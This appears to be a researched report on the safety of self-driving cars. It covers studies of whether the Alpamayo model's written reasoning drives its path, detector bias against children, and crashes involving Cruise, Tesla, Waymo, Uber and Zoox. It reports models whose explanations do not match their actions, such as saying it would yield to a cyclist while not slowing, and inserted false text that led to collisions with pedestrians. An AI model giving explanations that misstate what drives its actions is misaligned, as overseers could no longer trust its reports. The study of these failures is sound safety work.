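A usable version of the correction would have to determine whether there is an obstacle and how far away it is, without being given either. Cercola and colleagues trained small decoders to estimate both from Alpamayo's visual signals and fed the estimates into the same correction.

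| Source of the obstacle's position | Contact, first six sites | Contact, six new sites |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58.1% | 65.0% |
| Exact geometry | 14.5% | 6.0% |
| Signals summarised over the whole image | 13.4% | 28.6% |
| The same, with a telephoto camera added | 16.1% | 18.5% |
| Signals read with their positions in the image kept | 16.3% | 11.7% |

The whole-image summary seems to work better than exact geometry at the first sites, but it also shortened plans on empty roads there by 4.63 metres. At the new sites it overestimated short distances, so the correction came too late or not at all. A decoder that kept track of where in the image each signal came from avoided most of this error and did not shorten plans on empty roads. The model therefore already contains much of the information needed to stop.

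In the reconstructed real scenes, a decoder trained on CARLA images could no longer tell runs with a hazard from runs without one. After retraining on images from those scenes, it detected vehicles again, but it was better at telling a vehicle from an empty road than at telling a stopped vehicle from a moving one, so a car that used it might brake for ordinary traffic. The collision-free closed-loop result therefore applies only to the version with exact geometry.

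The model's written explanation was little help as a trigger. It raised the share of hazards caught from 71% to 87% when combined with a basic visual detector, but with the better decoder it added only 0.9 percentage points and increased false alarms by 16.7 points.

### Does the written reasoning govern the path?

NVIDIA intended the model's explanations to reflect its driving decisions. *Alpamayo-R1* describes training texts that each name one driving decision and only the causes that motivated it. *Commit2Drive* (2026) lists Alpamayo-R1 among several systems whose training rewards agreement between text and action, but notes that such rewards don't guarantee agreement.

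Cercola and colleagues tested the link between the model's explanations and its planned path by turning a stopped car sideways, 8 metres ahead. The share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance, which should have shrunk, grew by 0.41 metres. Most plans at 8 metres already came close to a stop, so the distance had little room to shrink. A sideways car also takes up less of the lane's length, which leaves slightly more room in front of it. The experiment shows that the text can change greatly while the path barely changes, but it doesn't show that the text never affects the path.

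Other experiments found that the model's explanations do affect its driving to some extent. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, replaced Alpamayo 1.5's explanations while it drove in the CARLA simulator. On an empty city street, text about a car ahead made it cover 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds. They then put obstacles on the road and kept inserting text that said the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. When the obstacle was a stopped car, the false text had no effect.

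The text seems to affect Alpamayo most when the image is less compelling. The size of the effect is uncertain because Alpamayo was trained on real images, and CARLA's graphics probably weaken its vision. Nguyen and colleagues treat their numbers as upper bounds.

These results also conflict with the collisions described earlier, because Alpamayo 1.5 stopped for the obstacle in every trial without inserted text. Each approach began at least 50 metres from the obstacle, which may have helped, although 40 metres was not enough in the reconstructed scenes. The model may also tend to stop whether or not anything is in its way. On an empty residential street in CARLA, it got stuck in all four runs while its text mentioned speed bumps and animals that weren't there.

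How the text affects the path differs between models. In tests by Manalu and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 responded to a rewritten decision, but deleting the text barely changed its path. Deleting the text moved AutoVLA's path by 0.67 metres, while rewriting the decision moved it by 0.26 metres. ORION's text affects its driving, but not through its meaning. Nguyen and colleagues found that repeating the single word "depicts" shortened ORION's path about twice as much as a coherent explanation that had accompanied braking.

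In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which parts of a scene were causing the car's behaviour and what would happen if they changed. Models that answered more questions correctly were not noticeably better or worse at planning accurate paths (the correlation was −0.1).

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action. An annotator compared Alpamayo's explanations for 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The model's paths often became more accurate even where its explanations stayed the same or got worse, so better driving did not depend on better reasoning.

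They also used an image generator to add hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 real scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's text was appropriate to the hazard in 16.9% of cases, and its path in 15.4%. Both were appropriate, for matching reasons, in only 4.6%, or about three scenes. If text and path were independent, we would expect both to be appropriate in about 2.6%, or roughly two scenes. In one example, the model generated text saying it would yield to a cyclist, then steered without slowing down.

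As a remedy, Foutter and colleagues trained a separate planner with a critic, a second model that scores whether the scene, explanation, stated decision and path agree with each other. Planners trained only for accurate paths were fully consistent in 43.4% of German test scenes, and training with the critic raised this to 61.4%. The average path error grew slightly, from 4.17 to 4.32 metres. The study used Google's Gemini model both to label the critic's training data and to evaluate the results, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases.

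The model responded to the painted hazards in both its text and its path in 7.6% of scenes. Foutter and colleagues describe this as 1.6 times Alpamayo's rate, but the difference is about two scenes. The model responded in its path alone in 31.8% of scenes, compared with 24.2% for the planner trained only on accuracy. Foutter and colleagues point out that even an explanation consistent with the path can be a rationalisation, because the model may compute its path without using the text.

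### When the failure begins in perception

The case for a failure to act is strongest for stopped vehicles at short range. Cercola and colleagues tested only simulated or reconstructed hazards. The hazards in their closed-loop tests were all vehicles, and those in their decoder test were all within 30 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 34 metres to stop with ordinary braking of 2.8 metres per second squared, so it has to detect an obstacle from further away than that.

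Small vision-language models get worse at those distances. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, trained linear decoders on CARLA images that differed only in whether a pedestrian or a traffic barrel was present. The decoders were almost perfect for objects 5 to 20 metres away and less accurate at 30 to 50 metres. The decoders also detected pedestrians more reliably than barrels, especially at long range. Barrels are smaller and probably rarer in the pretraining data, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

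Unlike Cercola and colleagues, Theodoridis and colleagues also checked whether the decoded signals affect the model's output. When they shifted the internal signals in the direction the decoder had learned for "no pedestrian", a model left the pedestrian out of its description but still described the rest of the scene accurately. They found both perceptual failures, where the decoder can't find the information in the model's internal signals, and cognitive failures, where it can but the model still answers wrongly.

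Perceptual failures are likely to be more common with truly new objects. In Fail2Drive, two models often misclassified or ignored compact animals such as pigs and crocodiles. Alpamayo 1.5 responded in its text to only about one in six of the painted hazards, but named an inserted pedestrian in the great majority of ReactBench-AD's scenes. The image generator's style, which was also new to the model, may partly explain that difference.

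Cercola and colleagues tested their decoders at new sites, but not on kinds of obstacle missing from the decoders' training data. Even a near-perfect AUC would therefore not show whether a model that fails on a crocodile failed to see it or failed to act on it. To find out, researchers would have to train the decoder only on familiar obstacles and then test it on crocodiles. If the decoder missed them, the model might not represent the animal at all, or might represent it in a form that this decoder cannot detect.

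## Are children handled worse than adults?

Driving datasets contain far fewer children than adults, and children are smaller and move less predictably. A car could handle children worse by failing to detect them, failing to anticipate a sudden movement, or driving too fast where they are likely to appear. Controlled experiments exist only for detection. The rest of the evidence comes from companies, campaigners and crash investigators, and little of it compares children with adults directly.

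### How often detectors miss children

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight pedestrian detectors, which are networks that draw a box around each person in an image. They used street images from four public collections and labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children, leaving out anyone less than 50 pixels tall or largely hidden. A detector missed a person if none of its boxes overlapped the correct one by more than half. The miss rate is then

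miss rate = people missed / people labelled

On average, the detectors missed 23.75% of adults and 43.89% of children, so they missed children nearly twice as often. The difference is 20.14 percentage points, though it appears in the paper as 20.14% higher.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster RCNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.0 |
| Cascade RCNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2 |
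| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 3.1 |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 1.4 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 1.3 |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 1.5 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 1.4 |

The detectors with the largest relative gap between children and adults also missed the fewest children. A child would be much safer with Faster RCNN than with PRNet, even though PRNet has a smaller relative gap. The ratio alone is therefore a poor guide to choosing a detector for a car.

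An earlier audit, Brandão's *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), found a smaller gap in the same direction. It compared 33 detection methods on one set of urban photographs. Of these, 27 had a higher miss rate for children than for adults, including all of the 24 best, and the ratio of the child to the adult miss rate averaged 1.3. Only about 41 of the 589 labelled people (7%) were children, and Brandão did all the labelling alone. Most of the methods were also older designs that deep networks have since replaced.

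At night, the average miss rate in Li and colleagues' study rose to 37.7% for adults and 63.2% for children. The exact rate for children is uncertain because the night data included only about 70 of them.

### Too few children or too few pixels?

Neither study shows that a shortage of children in the training data caused the gap. Li and colleagues suggest that children's small size causes it, because a small box gives the detector less information. They observed that the boxes around children tended to be small, as did the boxes around people the detectors missed. That fits their explanation, but a better test would compare children with adults who look equally small because they are further away. If the gap disappeared, size would explain it; otherwise the cause would have to be something else about children, such as their proportions, postures or rarity in training.

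Li and colleagues checked whether the imbalance in their test images mattered. They removed adults at random until only a fifth were left, and the gap stayed about the same. For YOLOX, it went from 29.8 points to 28.4. But this changed the test images, not the trained detectors, so it shows only that the comparison is stable. To find out whether missing training data is the cause, someone would have to train the same detector twice, once with many more children, and test both versions on the same images.

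Brandão's results are weak evidence that the training data matters. The six methods trained on the combined INRIA and Caltech datasets missed children 1.7 times as often as adults. Two methods trained on a set listed as INRIA+ missed children slightly less often than adults. However, the methods also differed in other ways, and two is a very small sample.

The miss rates also can't be read as collision rates. They apply to single images, while a car sees the same child many times as it approaches. If misses were independent, a detector that missed 43.89% of children in each frame would miss a child in ten successive frames with probability

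0.4389¹⁰ ≈ 0.0003

Misses aren't independent, because a crouching child is usually still crouching half a second later. The true figure is therefore between 0.03% and 44%, a range too wide to be useful. Many cars also have lidar, and an end-to-end planner may not rely on a separate detector at all. These studies are good evidence that widely used detectors had a gap, but only weak evidence about how current driving models treat children.

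### The dummy that Cruise's software recognised

In November 2023, The Intercept published an article based on internal documents from Cruise, the self-driving division of General Motors. The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children* summarised the article as saying that the company knew its cars had problems detecting children but kept the cars on the street. In one test drive, the software recognised a child-sized dummy, but the car still hit it at 28 mph (45 km/h).

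The documents matter because they came from inside the company, which could examine its own system in ways outsiders could not. In the dummy collision, however, the software failed to act on what it had recognised, which is different from the detection problem in the headline.

Cruise replied that it estimated the risk of hitting a child at one collision in 300 million miles. That rate alone doesn't show how well the car avoids children, because it also depends on how often they step in front of it. Suppose a child steps in front of the car once every 3 million miles (an invented figure). One collision in 300 million miles would then mean that the car avoids 99 of every 100 children. If a child steps out only once every 300 million miles, the same rate would mean that the car hits every one.

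Such a figure is also hard to confirm by driving. A company would need to drive about 900 million miles without a collision to be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher, because a fleet with exactly that rate would have about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of driving that far without one. Cruise almost certainly estimated its number rather than counting collisions.

### Child-sized dummies in front of Teslas

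The best-known public tests come from the Dawn Project, a group that campaigns to ban Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD). Its founder, Dan O'Dowd, also runs Green Hills Software, which sells to the car industry. *Controversy Erupts Over Video of FSD Tesla Striking Child Mannequin* (Stumpf, 2022) points out that Green Hills also competes in the market for automated driving. According to IoT World Today (2022), a professional test driver took a Tesla to a track in Rosamond, California, on 21 June 2022, where it repeatedly hit a stationary, child-sized mannequin.

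Critics first argued that FSD had never been on, because the edited video showed no icon for the system and the planned path on the screen was grey. The Dawn Project then released raw cabin footage in which FSD did appear to be active, and the driver signed a sworn statement that it was, so this objection now looks weak. *Elon Musk deploys team of lawyers to scrub damaging Tesla self-driving video* (Hetzner, 2022) quotes a letter from Tesla's lawyers, who complained more broadly that the tests "misuse and misrepresent" the technology and ignored recognised tests by independent agencies.

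Tesla owners then filmed their own tests with mannequins. Stumpf reports that some cars avoided the mannequins and others hit them. The tests had no common protocol, but the mixed results suggest that the outcome depended on details of the set-up. They also make it hard to treat the Dawn Project's result as typical or to accept Tesla's dismissal of it.

In a later series of 15 runs, the Dawn Project moved the mannequins across the car's path as it drove at speeds between 15 and 55 mph, and reported a collision in every run. At 15 mph the car hit a mannequin 29 inches (74 centimetres) tall, and at 20 mph it hit one 4 feet tall. A further test in June 2025 added a school bus. According to Streetsblog USA's *Are Tesla's First Robotaxis Safe for U.S. Roads?* (2025), volunteers on a street in Austin, Texas, let a Tesla Model Y accelerate to 25 mph towards a bus on the other side of the road. The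 bus driver switched on the flashing red lights and extended the stop arm, and a volunteer put a child-sized dummy into the car's path. The car passed the bus and hit the dummy in all eight runs.

A test with a moving dummy is fair only if the dummy appears early enough for the car to stop. At 25 mph, a car needs about 8 metres to stop, even if it brakes immediately and as hard as a dry road normally allows, so anyone who controls the dummy can make a collision unavoidable by releasing it late. But the car should have stopped for the bus's lights and stop arm whether or not a dummy appeared, and it had a few hundred yards to do so.

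Jalopnik's *Tesla Running So-Called 'Full Self-Driving' Software Splatters 'Child' In School Bus Test* adds that the car classified the dummy as a pedestrian but didn't slow down. If so, the failure resembles Cruise's. Engadget's *Tesla blows past stopped school bus and hits kid-sized dummies* notes that this version of the software requires an attentive driver, who would be expected to brake. The test therefore shows what the software did when nobody intervened, which is reasonable to test before removing the driver.

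None of this shows that the cars handle children worse than adults. To show that, the testers would need to repeat the runs with an adult-sized dummy at the same place and speed. Several research models planned paths into ordinary pedestrians inserted into their camera images, so a car that hits a child-sized dummy might also hit an adult-sized one.

### A child steps out in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reported in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the girl came out from behind a tall SUV, and that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Using its own peer-reviewed model, Waymo estimated that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation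 would have hit her at about 14 mph.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) released preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Video showed five vehicles queuing at a stop sign in the oncoming lane at about 8:30 am. A girl got out of the fifth one, walked towards its front and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The automated car hit her with its front right corner. She reported minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

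These findings agree with Waymo's on the main events, and the NTSB also gives the car's speed as 17 mph. They do not independently confirm the speed at contact or that the car detected her immediately. If Waymo's account is right, though, the crash wasn't a failure to detect a child, because the car couldn't have seen her any earlier.

The comparison with a human depends on a small difference in when braking starts. If both drivers brake at 8 metres per second squared, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.2 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes about 1.2 metres. The car would therefore have begun braking 2 metres earlier, or about a quarter of a second at 17 mph. A computer would quite plausibly react that much faster than a person.

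But the comparison starts when the girl comes into view, and it gives the human the same approach speed. The more important question may be whether 17 mph was slow enough. For a car that brakes with constant force over a fixed distance,

(speed at contact)² = (approach speed)² − k

where k depends only on the braking force and the distance. Waymo's figures give k = 17² − 6² = 253. With the same distance and force, other approach speeds would have led to these results:

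| Approach speed | Speed at contact |
|---|---|
| 25 mph | 19 mph |
| 20 mph | 12 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph |
| 15 mph | None; the car stops in time |

This rough calculation assumes the girl comes into view when the car is at the same place in each approach, and it leaves out the distance the car covers before the brakes take hold. Including that distance would make the faster approaches worse and the slower one better.

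The table gives some support to both sides. The car approached at 17 mph, well below the site's 25 mph limit, and the impact would have been much harder at 25 mph. But approaching 2 mph slower might have avoided the contact. A school zone with a 15 mph limit had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before the crash site. The car may have obeyed that limit, since a car leaving the zone at 15 mph could reach 17 mph within a few metres by accelerating gently.

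The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, is investigating whether a Waymo vehicle that struck a child near a school at drop-off time exercised appropriate caution and kept to the speed limits. Its opening notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

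The notice describes the girl running from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB describes her leaving a car in a queue. The difference matters because a line of stopped cars outside a school in the morning is a strong sign that doors are about to open. The Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the same school, so it had passed the scene at close range. An attentive parent who knew the street might well have driven past very slowly, while many other drivers would have gone faster than 17 mph. Waymo's comparison covers neither kind of driver. As of its report of 3 March 2026, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause.

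This kind of caution would be difficult to learn by imitation. In nearly every recording of a car passing a school queue, no child runs out, so even drivers who don't slow down avoid a collision. A model that copied those drivers would match the data very well. The data includes children but lacks examples of drivers slowing down for children they can't yet see.

### Stopped school buses

The flashing red lights on a school bus mark where children are likely to be, so a car doesn't have to infer it. Waymo's cars have still repeatedly driven past buses with these lights flashing. In December 2025 the company recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. A feature in the software kept the cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. After an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted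 other road users' behavior, it sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a bus as obstructing it, and the car drove on. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

The cars' software had detected that they should stop, but two aims conflicted, and the company traced the conflict to a particular release. The filing describes a system with identifiable features for particular situations, so it provides little evidence about how a purely end-to-end model would handle a school bus.

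Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025, but the problem continued. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Here the software chose a sensible fallback and a person gave it the wrong answer. (Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers on the scene did no better.)

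In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at 2,895. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026), the agency said most of the reported incidents happened after the fix. Some may have had the same cause as the Austin incident, which a software change to the car's priorities could not have prevented.

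### Which cases are evidence of missing data?

The two detector studies come closest to showing that children are handled worse because they are rare in training data, since street images contain few children and detectors miss them more often than adults. But children's small size is a serious alternative explanation, and neither study includes an experiment that separates the effect of size from the effect of rarity.

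A missing category is unlikely to explain the collisions with dummies that Cruise's and Tesla's software reportedly recognised. The training data may still have lacked examples of emergency stops for a small person directly ahead, but a planner that gives too little weight to what it detects would produce the same collision. Distinguishing these explanations would require access to the training data or the model's internal signals. The 2022 Tesla tests are harder to classify because it is unclear whether the software recognised the mannequins as people.

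If Waymo's account of the detection is correct, the Santa Monica crash is not evidence that children were missing from its data. The crash may turn out to be evidence of too little caution, which could come from the training data, a deliberate choice of speed, or both. The school bus failures that have been explained are the clearest examples of failures not caused by missing data. One came from a feature meant to keep traffic moving and another from a human's wrong answer, and more recordings of children would have prevented neither.

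## What should a car do about a plastic bag or an object it cannot identify?

A car that meets an object it can't identify can drive into something solid or brake hard for something harmless. Both errors are possible with a plastic bag in the lane, because an empty bag and one full of rubble can look the same. With a given set of sensors and software, engineers can usually make one error rarer only by making the other more common, so they have to decide how many needless stops to accept for each collision they prevent.

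### When braking is worth it

Let p be the probability that the object is solid, H the harm of hitting it if it is, and B the harm of braking. Assume for now that hitting a soft object does no harm and that braking always prevents the collision. The expected harm of driving on is then

p · H + (1 − p) · 0 = p · H

and the harm of braking is B either way. Braking is the better choice when

p · H > B, or equivalently p > B / H

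Suppose a firm stop on an empty road has a harm of 1 and hitting a bag of rubble has a harm of 50 (both numbers are invented). The car should brake once the probability that the bag contains rubble exceeds 1/50, or 2%.

An unidentified object may be one of several things, and then the car should brake if the sum of pᵢ · Hᵢ over all of them exceeds B. Say the shape is an empty bag with probability 94.9%, a bag of rubble with probability 5% and a crouching child with probability 0.1%, and that hitting a child has a harm of 100,000. The sum is

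0.949 × 0 + 0.05 × 50 + 0.001 × 100,000 = 102.5

The remote chance that the object is a child adds 40 times as much to the expected harm as the much greater chance that it is rubble, but a car that acts only on the most probable label would drive on.

The harm of braking varies too. In Popular Science's *Why are ‘driverless’ cars still hitting things?*, the engineer Sayan Mitra describes a small cooler falling off a truck on a busy highway while another vehicle tailgates the automated car. Hard braking could cause a pile-up. If the tailgater raises B from 1 to 30, the threshold for a bag of rubble rises from 2% to 60%.

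Sometimes braking only softens the impact. If it reduces the harm from H to H′, the car should brake when p · (H − H′) > B.

A model trained by imitation computes none of these quantities. Its training error counts an extra metre of error the same whether the car would hit a bag or a child. At best, the model learns the trade-off that the recorded drivers made, and only for the objects they encountered.

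### Why most alarms are false

Real obstacles are rare, which makes even a good detector wrong most of the time that it raises an alarm. Suppose a car meets one real hazard per 100,000 km, detects 99% of them and raises one false alarm per 1,000 km. Over 100,000 km, it stops 0.99 times for real hazards and 100 times for nothing, so the share of needless stops is

100 / (100 + 0.99) ≈ 99%

Each year, someone who travels 15,000 km in this car would sit through 15 needless stops, and they would meet a real hazard about once in seven years. Passengers therefore complain about the false alarms and seldom see an alarm prevent a collision. Engineers who respond to the complaints will be tempted to suppress alarms.

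The car may be right to brake even though about 99% of its alarms are false. By the braking rule, it should stop for a 1% chance of a real hazard if hitting that hazard would be more than about 100 times as bad as stopping. Hitting a person is surely that much worse than stopping, though hitting a cardboard box may not be.

Suppose engineers now set a stricter threshold, which cuts false alarms to one per 10,000 km but lowers detection to 80%. For a fleet that drives 10 million km and meets 100 hazards, the results would be:

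| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Needless stops | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Hazards missed | 1 | 20 |
| Share of stops that are needless | 99% | 93% |

The change avoids 9,000 needless stops and adds 19 collisions. It is worthwhile only if a collision is less than about 474 times as bad as a needless stop (9,000 / 19). Even with the change, 93% of stops would still be needless, so the complaints would probably continue.

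### The 2018 crash in Tempe

The best-documented case of suppressed braking is the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. An Uber test car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car had lidar, radar and cameras, and the NTSB found that it detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, while travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h).

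The software then kept changing its classification. It labelled unknown objects "other". The last column below gives a rough estimate of the steady braking, in metres per second squared, needed to stop the car in time, based on its speed and the time left.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 1.8 |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | 1.9 |
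| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | 2.4 |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 2.6 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the next lane | 2.6 to 3.7 |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | 3.8 |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path | 6.5 |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 8.0 |

Each time the software changed the object's label, it discarded the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of which appeared to be standing still. The software also assigned no goal to unidentified objects, which it labeled "other". It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path, a policy that failed here because the woman was walking.

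Ordinary braking would have prevented the collision until about three and a half seconds before impact. By the time the software predicted a collision, only an emergency stop could have prevented it. Uber defined an emergency as one that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the investigators it had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres.

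After that second, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. If braking could only soften the impact, the car instead sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. Uber relied on the human operator to intervene, but she had been looking down for most of the six seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The delay by itself probably made only a modest difference. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the suppression began. The following estimates assume that it had braked from that moment up to its limit of 7 metres per second squared:

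| How quickly braking could build up | Approximate speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 5 m/s³, the limit at the time | 35 mph |
| 20 m/s³, the limit Uber later adopted | 23 mph |
| Instantly | 17 mph |

Removing the delay but keeping the old limit would have reduced the impact speed by only about 4 mph. Losing the tracking history mattered more, because it used up the seconds in which gentle braking would have worked.

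Two anonymous sources at Uber told The Information that the company had "tuned" its emergency braking to be less sensitive to unidentified objects, according to Streetsblog California's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018). This is a press account, not a finding of the investigation, but it fits the reason Uber gave for the delay.

Uber later removed the delay, allowed hard braking to soften a collision, and kept an object's history when its label changed. In NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company said these changes had not increased false alarms. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because Uber was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. The company also replayed the crash data through newer software, which classified Herzberg correctly at about 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original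 moment of impact. This is also weak evidence, because engineers who already know how a system failed can be expected to fix that case.

Uber's system was modular, so the crash is not an example of an end-to-end model failing. Investigators found that the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", but it is unclear whether the training data lacked people pushing bicycles. Unlike Uber's system, an end-to-end model has no explicit list of labels, but its plan could waver in much the same way if it treats new objects like the familiar ones they most resemble.

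### Braking for nothing

Tesla drivers have long reported the opposite error, which they call phantom braking. NHTSA had 354 complaints when it opened an inquiry into an estimated 416,000 cars (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022). When the agency closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026, it covered 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reported incidents (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2026). Typically, a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, even though the driver saw no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many drivers described sunny weather and shadows on the road.

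NHTSA identified no crashes. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely, and drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The agency cited the "low demonstrated hazard" and took no action, but said it had not ruled out a defect.

These figures suggest that a brief slowdown does little harm when an attentive driver can cancel it. They don't give a rate of false alarms, because most drivers never report one and NHTSA published no distances driven. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had changed its software in early 2022, which may well have helped, but complaints also rose and fell with publicity, so the decline may exaggerate the improvement.

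The cause is also uncertain. NHTSA noticed that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The inquiry covered ordinary adaptive cruise control as well as Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, and the agency did not say whether any of them was end-to-end. Unfamiliar objects do not obviously explain the behaviour, since shadows on a sunny road are very common in driving data.

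Needless braking can hurt people when it is hard or when nobody in the car overrides it. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concerns a fleet of only 258 vehicles run by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. The agency determined that Zoox vehicles contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. Each involved a vulnerable road user, meaning someone not protected by a car body. Zoox recalled the software because it may have "reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard" or wrongly anticipated a collision. It is unclear from this account what architecture the software used or what role, if any, unfamiliar objects played.

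The Zoox collisions are a reason to be cautious in interpreting the mild overreactions seen in simulation. A score based on route completion and infractions doesn't count the injury to a rider who runs into the back of the car.

### Debris and swerving

Human drivers face the same choice, and their crashes give some idea of the danger. *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2025) estimates that debris played a part in an average of about 53,000 police-reported crashes a year in the United States from 2018 to 2023, with about 5,500 injuries and 72 deaths annually.

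| How the debris led to the crash | Crashes per year | Deaths per year | Deaths per 1,000 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object fell from a vehicle or flew up | 23,284 | 17 | 0.7 |
| A vehicle hit an object lying in the road | 24,239 | 20 | 0.8 |
| A driver avoided an object and then crashed | 5,764 | 35 | 6.1 |

Crashes after an avoidance manoeuvre, usually a swerve, account for 11% of the total but 49% of the deaths. Per reported crash, they are about seven times as deadly as hitting an object in the road.

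These figures are not evidence that drivers should simply hit the object, because they exclude drivers who swerve successfully and those who run over a bag without damage. Drivers may also be more likely to swerve at high speed or for a large object, when the outcome would be worse whatever they did. The estimate of 35 deaths is uncertain, with a range of 21 to 49. The researchers obtained it by reading 901 police reports from Michigan and applying the share that actually involved debris to national crash counts. Only seven of those reports described a fatal crash after a driver tried to avoid debris.

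Still, the figures are a good reason to account for the risk of swerving when comparing it with braking. An automated car may have an advantage here, since its sensors can check the next lane continuously, while a startled driver may not look.

Debris can be hard to identify even after a crash. In 21% of the debris crashes in the Michigan reports, the police had still not identified the debris when they wrote their report. Vehicle parts, overwhelmingly tyres, accounted for about another 29%. The study counted dead animals as debris, but not live ones.

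### What lidar adds

In 2024, a Tesla Model 3 hit a deer that was standing in the road. The car did not brake, and the driver said Full Self-Driving was active. Mitra and another researcher, William Riggs, told Popular Science that the network may not have had enough training images of deer from that angle. Mitra also suggested that a small grey deer on grey pavement gave the cameras few features to detect. These are informed guesses, because neither researcher had examined Tesla's training data or the car's internal signals. It is also unclear from the account whether the software was end-to-end.

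Lidar might have helped, because it measures where surfaces are without needing to recognise them. It sends out a laser pulse and times the reflection. The distance is

d = c · t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time until the pulse returns. A pulse that comes back after 200 nanoseconds has hit something 30 metres away, whether that is a deer, a crocodile or a sofa.

Category-free obstacle detection applies the same idea in software. It divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates which are occupied, instead of drawing boxes around known kinds of object. This lets it detect an obstacle without identifying it. The input may come from lidar or cameras, but with cameras the software has to infer distances.

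The benefit is easiest to see if we split the probability p in the braking rule into two parts:

p = q · s

Here q is the probability that something is there, and s is the probability that it is solid if it is there. A shadow has no height, so good lidar data should bring q close to zero and prevent a needless stop. For a real bag, lidar brings q close to one but changes s little, because a pulse reflects the same way from an empty bag and a full one, and an occupied cell doesn't record the weight or stiffness of what fills it.

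Movement can also be a clue, because a bag that drifts in the wind is light. But a bag that lies still may be full, or it may be empty and either wet or caught on something. A model could learn from video to combine such clues, but the recordings seldom show what was in the bag, because most drivers go around it.

A car can also detect an object and still respond badly to it. In Tempe, lidar detected the unknown object, but the software treated it as stationary. A Waymo car, which has lidar, cameras and radar, reportedly killed a pet dog in a collision that the company called unavoidable. No evidence links that collision to missing training data.

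A car that underestimates the harm of a collision may hit an object it has detected, as a Waymo car did in Phoenix on 21 May 2024. It was pulling over at low speed in an alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo recalled the software in 672 vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), one of the conditions for such a collision was that the perception system "assigned a low damage score to the object". Waymo does not define the score, but it appears to be an estimate of the harm of a collision, much like H or p · H in the braking rule.

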